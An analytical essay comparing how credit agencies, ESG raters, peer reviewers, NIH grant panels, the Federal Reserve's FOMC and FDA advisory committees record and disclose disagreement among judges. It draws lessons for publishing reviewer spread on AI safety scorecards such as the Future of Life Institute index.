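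A split rating shows that two agencies reached different results, but not how strongly their committees disagreed. Suppose seven analysts had voted at each agency in 2011. If S&P's committee had voted 4–3 for AA+ and Moody's 4–3 for Aaa, one changed vote at either agency would have ended the split. If both votes had been unanimous, every analyst at one agency would have disagreed with every analyst at the other. In both cases, seven of the 14 analysts would have favoured each rating, and investors would have seen the same AA+ and Aaa.

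The split was also small, since the agencies were only one notch apart and all three still considered the United States an extremely safe borrower. Publishing the number of notches helps readers keep a disagreement in proportion. Saying only that the agencies disagree about America's credit would make the split sound much more serious.

### Disagreement as a measure of opacity

Donald Morgan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used disagreements between rating agencies to study which borrowers are hardest to judge. In *Rating Banks* (2002), he compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to new bonds issued between 1983 and 1993. The agencies disagreed more often about banks and insurers than about other companies, and one agency was more consistently the harsher in those disagreements.

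A simplified model shows why splits can reveal opacity. Suppose that each agency's rating equals the borrower's true quality, q, plus an independent error:

r₁ = q + e₁ and r₂ = q + e₂

The borrower's true quality cancels out of the difference between the two ratings, so if each error has variance σ², the difference has variance 2σ². A borrower in obvious trouble should get two similarly low ratings, while one whose risks are hard to observe should get ratings further apart, whether or not it is safe.

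Morgan traced the uncertainty about banks partly to loans and trading assets, whose risks are hard for outsiders to observe or easy for the bank to change. Banks' heavy borrowing made the problem worse. This interpretation is contested. Mark Flannery, Simon Kwan and Mahendrakumar Nimalendran (2004) studied how bank shares trade and found little sign that large banks were unusually opaque to stock investors. Two agencies may also disagree about a bank because their rating methods differ.

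Scorecard publishers have the same reason to report how much reviewers' grades vary for each company. The reviewers' unanimous F for DeepSeek on existential safety in December 2025 suggests that they had little doubt about the grade. Grades ranging from B to F might have meant that the company had disclosed too little to judge, though reviewers with different values could disagree as much even if it had disclosed everything.

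### Why ESG ratings diverge

ESG ratings assess how companies manage environmental, social and governance matters, such as emissions, working conditions and board independence. They resemble AI scorecards more than credit ratings do. A credit agency can eventually compare its ratings with the borrowers that defaulted, but ESG agencies and organisations that grade AI developers' safety practices have no single event to check their ratings against.

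In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared ESG ratings from six providers, including Moody's and S&P. The correlations between pairs of providers averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean that two providers' scores always rose and fell in proportion, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Credit ratings from the major agencies correlate far more closely, although the agencies often differ by about a notch.

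The researchers then worked out where the differences came from. They sorted the providers' 709 indicators into 64 shared categories and estimated how much weight each provider gave to each category. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source | Example | Share of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One provider judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
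| Scope | One provider counts lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weights | Both count lobbying, but one gives it more importance | 6% |

In an invented example, Provider A scores a company 8 for emissions and 6 for labour practices and weights them equally, for a rating of 7.0. Provider B scores the same company 6 and 4. Putting B's scores into A's formula lowers the rating to 5.0, so measurement accounts for 2.0 points. Berg and colleagues used a statistical version of this method.

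B also gives the company 2 for lobbying, which A ignores. Adding lobbying at a weight of 20%, with the other two at 40% each, lowers the rating to 4.4, so scope accounts for another 0.6. B's actual weights are 30% for emissions and 50% for labour, which lower the rating to 4.2, so weights account for the last 0.2 of the 2.8-point difference.

Differences in weights explained only a small share of the disagreement among these ESG ratings, so letting readers choose their own weights would have removed very little of it. Differences in scope mattered more, as they did when SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute ranked Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders. Differences in measurement mattered most, and readers can't resolve those without seeing the evidence and scores for each category.

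Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect," in which a provider that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. The provider's overall opinion of the company may have influenced its judgment of the details. A company's general reputation for safety could similarly raise an AI safety reviewer's grades for both governance and risk assessment.

Outsiders could look for this in SaferAI's scores for individual criteria. The Future of Life Institute collects only one letter grade per domain from each reviewer. Even if it published every grade, a reader who saw a B and a D for the same company couldn't tell whether the reviewers had measured its practices differently or weighted them differently.

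## Peer review of papers and grants

In peer review, scientific journals, conferences and research funders ask a few experts in the field to judge each paper or grant application. As on the Future of Life Institute's panel, the experts usually judge separately before someone combines the results. Publishers and funders differ widely in how much disagreement they reveal. Researchers have also measured that disagreement by giving the same work to separate groups of reviewers. None of the AI scorecards described above has tried this with a second panel.

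### Who gets to read the reviews

At a traditional journal, two or three reviewers send reports to an editor, who makes the decision and forwards the reports to the authors, usually without the reviewers' names. The journal doesn't show the reports to anyone else, so readers of a published paper can't tell whether a reviewer argued for rejecting it.

By contrast, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest conferences in AI research, publishes its reviews on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read each reviewer's score, comments and stated confidence, along with the authors' replies. Reviews of rejected papers are public too. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews for a batch of papers, also posts the reasons for each decision. When ICLR accepts a paper over one reviewer's objection, readers can see the low score, the reasons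 for it and the chair's answer.

OpenReview hides the reviewers' names and gives each reviewer a different code on every paper. Readers can therefore spot an outlying score but can't check whether the same person gives low scores to every paper.

In November 2025, researchers spotted ICLR papers and reviews apparently written by AI, and ran large-scale analyses to find more. ICLR (2025) thanked them and credited the discovery to its policy of making reviews and discussions public.

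Other publishers release reviews only for papers they accept. Nature (2025) announced that every research article submitted from 16 June that year and later published would link to the reviewers' reports and the authors' responses. Authors had been able to choose this since 2020. *Nature Communications* introduced the option in 2016 and made it compulsory in 2022, according to The Scientist's *Transparent Peer Review*. Research Information's *Nature makes transparent peer review standard for new submissions* reports that *Nature*'s reviewers stay anonymous unless they choose otherwise. *Nature* doesn't release reports on papers it rejects, so readers see only objections that the authors answered or the editors overruled.

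eLife, a journal for the life sciences, stopped making accept-or-reject decisions after review in 2023. Its editors still choose which papers to review, but they then publish each one with its reviews and a short assessment. The assessment uses a fixed vocabulary, which for the strength of the evidence runs from "inadequate" to "exceptional". The editor and reviewers settle on the wording together, so readers get something close to a consensus grade with the separate opinions attached.

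| | Who can read the reviews | Reviewers' scores | Reviews of rejected papers | Reviewers' names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional journal | Authors and editors | Not public | Not public | Usually hidden |
| ICLR | Anyone | Public | Public | Hidden |
| *Nature* | Anyone, after publication | No public scores | Not public | Reviewer's choice |
| eLife | Anyone | Shared assessment in standard terms | No rejections after review | Reviewer's choice |

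The Future of Life Institute says it keeps grades confidential to encourage candour, and journals have tested whether openness changes how reviewers behave. In a randomised trial at the *BMJ*, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) asked some reviewers to let authors know their names. These reviewers were more likely to decline to review, but the request made no important difference to the quality of reviews or to their recommendations. Giangiacomo Bravo and colleagues (2019) studied five journals that began publishing review reports and found no significant effect on reviewers' willingness to take part or on their recommendations, but only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to have their names published.

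This suggests that publishing reviews does little harm, while publishing reviewers' names makes it harder to recruit them. Reviewers of AI companies may have more reason to worry about being named. Researchers can rarely do much to someone who reviews their paper, but an AI company might fund the reviewer's university or control access to the models that the reviewer studies.

### How an NIH panel scores a grant

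The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has detailed rules for panel members who disagree. NIH's *Reviewer Guide* and NIH's *Study Section Chair's Discussion Cheat Sheet* (2025) set out most of the current procedure:

1. **Assignment.** NIH assigns each application to at least three members of a panel, and doesn't tell the applicant which ones.
2. **Preliminary scores.** Each assigned reviewer writes a critique and gives an overall impact score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). They also use this scale for the importance of the research and for its rigour and feasibility. A third factor, expertise and resources, gets only a two-way judgment.
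3. **Selection.** The panel normally discusses about half of the applications, those with the best preliminary scores. It currently discusses only 30–35%.
4. **Discussion.** The assigned reviewers announce their scores and explain them. The second and third concentrate on where they differ from the first, including any difference in how they weighted the factors. Then the whole panel joins in. NIH tells chairs that the goal is clarity, "NOT consensus".
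5. **Range.** The assigned reviewers announce their final scores, which may have changed. The lowest and highest of these set the range.
6. **Vote.** Every member without a conflict of interest scores the application privately. Members can score outside the range, but those who took no part in the discussion must first state their reason. They can't reopen the discussion.
7. **Result.** NIH averages the scores, rounds the average to one decimal place and multiplies it by 10. In an example from NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from one of NIH's institutes, an average of 1.34 becomes a final score of 13.

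The range gives the assigned reviewers a lot of influence. If they finish on 2, 2 and 3, the final score will be between 20 and 30 unless someone votes outside the range. One dissenter has little effect on the average. If 19 members of a 20-person panel give a 2 and one gives a 6, the final score is 22 instead of 20. The dissenter's reason therefore matters more than the score, because it might persuade others before they vote.

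In a mock review meeting that NIH staged for applicants in 2023, the three assigned reviewers gave a fictional application preliminary scores of 2, 3 and 5, on a scale where 1 is the best score. The 5 came from a behavioural neuroscientist who thought the animal experiments had poor controls. After hearing the others praise the project's potential, this reviewer moved to a 3 without withdrawing the objection, which the chair then summarised as a minor point. Someone who saw only the final range of 2 to 3 would see near agreement, and would not know that the only behavioural specialist among the three had first given the application a 5.

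In the second example, the three assigned reviewers gave scores of 3, 6 and 3. The reviewer who gave the 6 believed the applicant had misread a key study, and another panel member agreed. All three kept their scores after the discussion. The chair asked whether the panel had to keep going until it reached consensus, and the NIH official running the meeting said it didn't. The chair then told members to "vote their conscience" and not simply score the average of the range.

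The mock panel had nine members, and their final votes were not revealed. If six had given a 3 and three a 6, the final score would have been 40, the same as if all nine had given a 4.

### What happens to a minority view

After the meeting, NIH sends the applicant a summary statement with the assigned reviewers' critiques and, if the panel discussed the application, the overall score. NIH normally adds paragraphs describing the discussion, but its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) replaces these with one sentence on the degree of consensus in the vote and a list of the main points that drove the score. The change will stay in place for applications going to NIH's advisory councils in January 2027.

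The shorter format began as an emergency measure. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 left more than 32,000 applications unreviewed and forced NIH to cancel over 500 meetings. NIH cut its summaries to save time, but the degree of consensus was one of the few things it chose to keep. The Future of Life Institute has only 54 domain grades, compared with more than 35,000 applications in NIH's current round, but it doesn't publish a sentence on the degree of consensus for any of them.

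The summary statement records dissent from an assigned reviewer more fully than dissent from other panel members. It includes each assigned reviewer's full critique and scores for the individual factors. Panel members who weren't assigned to the application have no critique in the statement, so their objections can appear only in the sentence on consensus or in the list of main points. The September 2026 notice doesn't provide for a separate minority statement.

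The public sees almost none of this, since grant review meetings are closed (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) and summary statements go to the applicant, NIH staff and the advisory council that considers the application next. Each statement includes a roster of the reviewers, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements for Documenting Peer Review* (2021). Applicants know who the reviewers were but not which reviewer wrote each comment, and the same is true of the Future of Life Institute's panel.

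NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes withholding final scores and percentile rankings, even from the agency's own program staff. Staff would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top 25%), "competitive" (the next 25%) or "not discussed". NIH would still provide critiques and summaries of the discussion.

One of NIH's reasons is that scores are estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability". Broad categories would stop officials from reading too much into the difference between a 22 and a 24. But two nearly identical applications could still fall on opposite sides of the 25% line, and officials would no longer see how close they were. Keeping the scores and also showing officials how much the panel's scores varied would address the same problem without withholding information.

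### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, tested how far acceptance depended on who did the reviewing. They sent 170 papers to two independent committees, and 166 papers completed the process. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme that year, analysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021):

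| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. (Cortes and Lawrence print 25.0%, which looks like a slip.) They agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, but mostly on ones they both rejected. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

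If two committees each accepted a share *a* of the papers at random, they would disagree on a share 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them. In 2014 each committee accepted about 26%, so by chance they would have disagreed on about 39% of the papers. The real committees disagreed about a third less often.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) covers 882 papers that went to two committees:

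| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 39% | 35% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee didn't accept | About half | About half |

The kappa values, calculated here from the published rates, are about half the 0.67 that the Stanford-led team reported for its transparency index. The gap isn't surprising, because whether a company discloses the size of its training data is a much narrower question than whether a conference should accept a paper.

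Some of the disagreements in 2021 were marginal. Committees could mark a paper as one that the organisers might move up or down, and if these cases count as agreement, the rate of disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. Other disagreements were much larger, and in at least 13 cases one committee rejected a paper that the other picked as a "spotlight", a distinction above ordinary acceptance.

Cortes and Lawrence also modelled the scores that individual reviewers gave in 2014. In simplified form:

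score = *q* + *b* + *e*

Here *q* is the quality that reviewers in general would see in the paper, *b* is the reviewer's severity or leniency, and *e* is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After correcting for severity, the researchers attributed about half of the variation in scores to personal opinion. They then counted the papers' citations over the following seven years. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying the best ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but they give conferences something to compare scores with, which scorecards lack.

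### Grant reviewers who barely agreed

Pier (2017) assembled four panels of experienced NIH reviewers to discuss and score the same pool of applications. Discussion reduced the differences in scores within each panel but increased the differences between panels. A small spread after discussion is therefore weak evidence that a different panel would have reached the same score. If a scorecard's reviewers discussed their grades, readers would need to see the spread from both before and after the discussion.

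In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers rate 25 applications. They found essentially no agreement. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no closer together than two ratings of different applications.

That result sounds as if the scores were worthless, but the choice of applications may explain much of it. All 25 were strong. Elena Erosheva, Patrícia Martinková and Carole Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that agreement can appear to vanish when reviewers rate only the best applications. One common measure of agreement is

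reliability = V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q is how much the applications really vary in quality and V_e is how much reviewers' opinions of the same application vary. If both are 1, reliability is 0.5. If researchers keep only the best applications, so that V_q falls to 0.1, reliability drops to 0.09, although the reviewers are no less consistent than before. The 2018 study is good evidence that reviewers struggle to rank strong applications, but it doesn't show that they can't tell strong ones from weak ones.

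### What carries over to company grades

The same arithmetic applies to AI companies. In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, overall grades ran from a C+ to a D- or lower. Reviewers could agree well across all nine companies and still disagree about the order of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A single agreement statistic for the whole index would hide that disagreement, so the spread of reviewers' grades for each company would be more useful.

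The Institute's reviewers share one evidence file, but reviewers with the same evidence can still disagree, as the two NeurIPS committees did after reading the same papers.

A conference reviewer sees only a handful of the thousands of submissions, so a paper can suffer because it happened to get harsh reviewers. This matters much less for scorecards, which judge so few companies that the same people can grade all nine in a domain. But nine companies are too few for a precise estimate of how consistent the reviewers are.

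The number of reviewers matters too. Suppose that half of the variation in individual grades came from personal opinion, as at NeurIPS in 2014, and that reviewers' opinions were independent. The averages from two separate panels of *n* reviewers would then have a correlation of *n*/(*n* + 1):

| Reviewers on each panel | Correlation between the panels' averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
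| 3 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.88 |

The right share for AI companies is unknown. It may be lower than half because the companies differ so much, or higher because reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators. Either way, a domain's grade is considerably less reliable with two graders than with seven, and domains with two graders seem to have been common, judging by the July 2025 decimals.

NIH has also shown how reviewers weight criteria without publishing anyone's scores, by using regression to estimate how strongly each criterion influenced the overall score. Jacobson reports the results from before and after NIH simplified its criteria in 2025, based on more than 31,000 preliminary overall scores each time. Before the change, the influence of a project's approach was 0.65 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.25 for its significance and 0.09 for its innovation. Afterwards, the influence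 of rigour and feasibility was 0.56, and that of importance, which combines significance and innovation, was 0.46. The Future of Life Institute would have to ask reviewers to grade each of its indicators separately to do the same.

NIH's rule for scoring outside the range would be harder to copy, because reviewers can explain why they scored outside it only if they know the other scores before they finish. The Institute doesn't describe any stage at which its reviewers see each other's grades.

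### The OpenReview leak

ICLR can publish every score because its reviewers are anonymous. At 10:09 on the morning of 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview was exposing the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour, but somebody had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers (45% of the total), and the data was circulating online. The next day, ICLR found that one person had posted public comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers.

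Some authors and reviewers tried to collude, and outsiders harassed reviewers, intimidated them and offered them bribes. ICLR later said that reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. People may also have known about the bug since 11 November, so ICLR couldn't tell which of the reviewers' changes during the discussion period were honest.

ICLR froze the discussion, restored every review and score to what it was before the discussion began, and gave each paper a new area chair. The new chairs read the original reviews and the discussion so far, then judged how the discussion would probably have ended. Reviewers who had honestly changed their minds lost their updated scores, but the new chairs could still read their comments.

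ICLR found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it doesn't show that individual papers got the decision they would otherwise have received. The NeurIPS experiments showed that a conference can accept a similar share of papers while choosing quite different ones.

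Other conferences on OpenReview were less affected. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reported that the leak had very little effect on its reviewing system for language-technology research, because reviewers had already finished nearly all their reviews. The leak could have influenced only a small number of very late third reviews. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* warned that anyone who exploited or shared the leaked names would be violating its rules. ICML, another large AI conference, gave a similar warning in *To Our Reviewers* (2025) as it began recruiting reviewers for 2026.

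A scorecard that published individual grades only after they were final would avoid the worst of what happened at ICLR, where people could still pressure reviewers to change their scores. Companies could still retaliate against a reviewer or pressure them before the next edition. The Future of Life Institute names its seven reviewers, so a company might work out who gave which grade without any leak. Some of this risk already exists even though the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, because if someone stole the grading sheets before publication, companies could pressure the reviewers.

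## Central banks and drug advisory panels

Some expert committees publish their members' positions on purpose, unlike ICLR, which never meant to reveal its reviewers' names. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve, names everyone who votes against a decision. Outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs also vote by name. The Future of Life Institute says it keeps grades confidential because this makes reviewers more candid, and these committees offer a way to test that claim.

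### Votes, transcripts and dots

Nineteen people take part in FOMC meetings when every seat is filled: seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks. Only 12 of them vote at any one time. The governors and the New York president always vote, and the other 11 presidents take turns filling the remaining four voting seats.

The FOMC publishes its vote in a statement as soon as a meeting ends. On 28 October 2026, the committee voted 10–2 to keep its target for interest rates at 3.75 to 4%. The statement named the dissenters, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, who both wanted to raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point (Dow Jones, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026). The minutes, published about three weeks later, summarise dissenters' reasons, and some dissenters also publish their own statements. This is close to the fullest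 level of disclosure, named grades with minority statements.

The Federal Reserve also publishes a nearly complete transcript of each meeting after five years. The transcripts show what every participant said, including those without a vote.

The third form of disclosure is the "dot plot", a chart the Federal Reserve has published four times a year since 2012. Each participant submits a projection of where interest rates should go, and the chart shows each one as an unlabelled dot. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*, reported that the June 2026 chart had 18 dots. Nine participants thought rates would have to rise by the end of the year, eight favoured no change and one favoured a cut. The median was therefore halfway between no change and a quarter-point rise, a position nobody had taken. Readers who saw only the median would have missed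 an almost even split.

The Fed's dot plot doesn't link a participant's dot to the same person's forecasts for inflation and jobs, so readers can't tell whether someone wants higher rates because they expect more inflation or because they are less willing to tolerate it. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes how policymakers who seem to differ in how much inflation they will accept often turn out to disagree about how many jobs would be lost in bringing it down. More evidence could help settle a disagreement about job losses.

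### Changes in 2026

Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, did not submit a dot for the Fed's dot plot in June 2026. He announced a review of the Fed's communications, including the dot plot, and said a new framework could be in place by year-end. In *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, Hoffman (2026) thought Warsh was probably right that the dot plot's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

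Warsh mainly objects that publishing projections ties policymakers to a path for interest rates even when the economy changes. This objection has little to do with candour, and it applies only weakly to AI scorecards because their reviewers grade what companies have already done.

The committee will also vote on rates less often. Gerlach (2026) reports in *Fewer Fed Meetings, More Consequential Decisions?* that the committee will go from eight rate-setting meetings in 2026 to seven in 2027 and six in 2028, and will use the other meetings to discuss strategy. With 12 voters, individual votes on rates would fall from 96 in 2026 to 72 in 2028.

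### Why votes understate disagreement

FOMC members often argue against the interest rate the chair proposes and then vote for it. In a 2005 article, the economist Ellen Meade compared members' votes from 1989 to 1997 with what they had said in transcripts. She found that members voiced disagreement about 30% of the time but dissented in only about 7.5% of votes. A 12–0 vote may mean only that nobody disagreed strongly enough to oppose the chair in public. A scorecard reviewer who grades alone can record a mild disagreement by choosing a C+ instead of a C.

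The number of dissenting votes also depends on members' relationship with the chair. Calomiris (2020) gives totals for 1957 to 2013 and for the period from 1994, which allow a comparison of the years before and after the committee's members learned that their discussions would become public:

| | 1957–1993 | 1994–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissents by regional presidents | 169 (4.6 a year) | 72 (3.6 a year) |
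| Dissents by governors | 204 (5.5 a year) | 4 (0.2 a year) |

Governors almost stopped dissenting, while presidents dissented only about a fifth less often. Calomiris argues that members now negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. This is easier for governors, who work in the same buildings as the chair. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that the chair visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

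The FOMC published votes by name before 1993, so naming alone can't explain why governors dissented less afterward. The decline also didn't last. In July 2025, two governors dissented at the same meeting for the first time since 1993.

Cook, who dissented in October 2026, is also a governor, and President Trump is trying to fire her (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*). Trump appointed Warsh expecting lower rates, so Cook publicly voted for the opposite of what the president wanted. Her vote shows that an expert under pressure can dissent by name, though others in her position might have kept quiet.

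### What changed when members knew they were on the record

FOMC staff had recorded meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed staff later erased the tapes, and didn't know that typed transcripts survived in the archives. Most found out in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would release future ones too.

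Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had warned Congress that publication would discourage members from trying out half-formed ideas and reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Future of Life Institute makes much the same argument about grades.

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares what committee members said before and after they knew that the public would read it. The change suited a study because it came as a surprise and the committee hadn't made it to improve its discussions. The paper covers 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006, all chaired by Greenspan.

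They examined two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, usually after weeks of preparation. In the second, the chair proposes a policy and the other members respond, so they have to improvise more and have a clear position to agree or disagree with.

The researchers counted how often members spoke and how much they used numbers. To measure what members talked about, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together into topics. It then estimates how much of each statement belongs to each topic. A member who covered inflation, jobs, trade and banking would have a wider range of topics than one who spoke only about inflation.

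After 1993, members interacted less, sounded more scripted and used more numbers. But the economy was also changing, which could have altered the discussions anyway, so Hansen and colleagues compared members with more and less experience of setting monetary policy. New members have more to prove, so publication should affect them more. If new members' use of numbers rose from 10 per statement to 16, while experienced members' rose from 10 to 12, the researchers would attribute two of the new members' extra six numbers to changes that affected everyone, and the other four to new members' greater concern for their reputations.

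The comparison showed that when describing the economy, less experienced members used more numbers and covered more topics than before, relative to their colleagues, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. But when discussing policy, they spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Greenspan's warning was therefore partly right, but publication also had a benefit he had not mentioned.

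To weigh the gain from better preparation against the loss from conformity, the researchers measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others discussed later. Less experienced members became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the gain was at least as important as the loss. This is reasonable evidence that new members contributed more useful information, but influence over topics doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates. The method also can't detect effects that were equally strong for new and experienced members.

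Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had already used the same event to study whether members concerned about their careers would become more reluctant to disagree. They found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with the chair once they knew about the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues also found that publishing the discussion made people more cautious about dissenting aloud, but they looked for a benefit of openness as well as a possible drawback.

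Confidential discussions had never been free of such pressure, because colleagues in the room still heard what each member said. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Federal Reserve Bank, said that a young president with a career to build and a family to feed tended to be "more moderate in his opposition to Governors". A 1987 book quoted the remark, six years before members learned about the transcripts.

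Central banks can also keep the debate private while publishing the positions that members reach. Warsh recommended this to the Bank of England in a 2014 review. The Bank's rate-setters would first deliberate without a transcript, then state their positions at a meeting whose transcript the Bank would publish after eight years. The Bank adopted the plan. In *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Hays reports that Meade expects Warsh to encourage more open debate at the Federal Reserve too.

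### How FDA advisers vote

When the FDA is unsure whether to approve a drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts, mostly doctors and researchers. The committee hears from the company and from FDA staff, usually in public, and often votes on a specific question, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Each member's vote goes on the record under their name, and members then explain their votes. The FDA doesn't have to follow the result.

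Members of FDA advisory panels used to vote one after another. The FDA began switching to simultaneous voting in 2007 because of concern that the first votes could influence later ones. Members now vote at the same time, for example by pressing buttons, and see how their colleagues voted only after everyone has finished.

A simple example shows how much the order could matter. Suppose that seven members are equally well informed and know it. Two think the committee should recommend a drug and five think it shouldn't, but the two supporters happen to vote first:

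| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Yes–no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private opinion | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | 2–5 |
| Vote in sequence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7–0 |
| Simultaneous vote | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | 2–5 |

The third member has heard two opinions in favour and has only their own against, so they reasonably vote yes. The fourth learns nothing new from the third vote, so they reason the same way and also vote yes, as does everyone after them. The committee unanimously recommends a drug that most of its members privately opposed. Real members are more stubborn and have already heard one another's arguments, but they could still feel some of the same pressure.

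*Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord, 2018) uses a statistical model of members' votes and finds signs that those voting in sequence followed earlier votes. The evidence is indirect because the study had to infer what members privately thought. It supports the FDA's reason for ending sequential voting better than it shows how much the change improved the committees' advice.

Philippe Urfalino and Pascaline Costa (2015) call the FDA's new system "secret-public voting", because votes are secret while members cast them and public afterwards. The FDA dealt with the influence of colleagues by changing when members saw each other's votes, and it kept members' names attached to their votes.

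Like AI scorecard reviewers, FDA advisers judge companies that have a lot to lose. They sometimes give harsh verdicts even though they are named. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 experts whether one trial of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three committee members resigned.

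Such votes don't rule out that naming affects candour. Some members might have been even harsher in a secret ballot, and experts who dislike public votes may never join a committee, much as naming put off some reviewers in the *BMJ* trial.

### Hiding names without hiding the spread

The 1993 studies give the best evidence that confidentiality encourages candour, but they tested the effect of publishing everything members said, under their names. Members knew that outsiders would read even their questions and tentative ideas. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers apparently grade without discussion, so they should feel less pressure to agree with one another, though they may still worry about how companies would react.

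Publishing reviewers' names could also make grades more extreme. Hansen and colleagues describe theories in which people who doubt their ability conform to avoid being the only one who is wrong, while confident people take bold positions to impress others. A reviewer might give a company an F partly to look tough.

The dot plot shows that a committee can publish its members' numbers without their names. Neither of the 1993 studies tested whether this is harmless, but the pressures they describe depend on outsiders knowing who said what. A scorecard publisher could therefore cite them as a reason to keep reviewers' names off their grades, but not as a reason to withhold the range or standard deviation.

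The best such argument is that anonymity is weak in small groups. When the June 2026 dot plot appeared with one dot missing, Warsh told reporters whose it was. In September 2025 one dot was far below the others, and observers quickly guessed that it belonged to Stephen Miran, a new governor, because votes are published by name and he had just cast the only one for a larger rate cut. Miran later confirmed it.

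Outliers are the easiest reviewers to identify in this way and the most likely to need protection. The Institute's panel has only seven members, fewer than half as many as the FOMC, and some of them comment publicly on the companies they grade. If a domain had only two graders, publishing the standard deviation with the exact average would reveal both grades, though not which reviewer gave which. With more graders, a standard deviation reveals much less than a row of individual grades, so the argument against publishing a summary of the spread is weaker.

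## The practices compared, and what a scorecard could publish

| | Who judges | Do they confer? | Records kept | What the public sees | Names on individual judgments | Where dissent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Seven outside experts | No discussion described | Letter grades, optional reasons | Average grades, selected comments | No, though the panel is named | Unattributed quotations |
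| SaferAI | Its own researchers | Yes | Scores and reasons | Agreed scores and reasons | No | Settled in review |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Two researchers per score | After scoring separately | Both scores | Agreed scores, one agreement rate | No | Settled in discussion |
| AI Lab Watch | One author | No | One set of scores | The scores | Yes | Readers and other scorecards |
| IPCC | Teams of scientists; governments approve the summary | Yes | Drafts, comments, replies | All of these, with ratings of agreement | Not on authors' ratings | Chapter, annex or footnote |
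| International AI Safety Report | More than 30 writers and a chair | Yes | Comments on drafts | Text describing differing views | No | The text, or a short note |
| Moody's | A rating committee | Yes | Vote results | Rating and main reasons | No | Stays inside |
| Fitch | Five to nine members | Yes | Votes only on appeal | Rating and main reasons | No | Internal appeal |
| ICLR | Reviewers and an area chair | Yes, online | Scores, comments, confidence | All of these | No | The public review |
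| *Nature* | Reviewers advise an editor | Usually not | Reports and replies | Both, for published papers | Reviewer's choice | The reviewer's report |
| eLife | An editor and reviewers | Yes, on the assessment | Reviews | Reviews and a joint assessment | Reviewer's choice | The review |
| NIH | A grant panel | Yes, before a private vote | Scores and critiques | Almost nothing | No | The applicant's summary |
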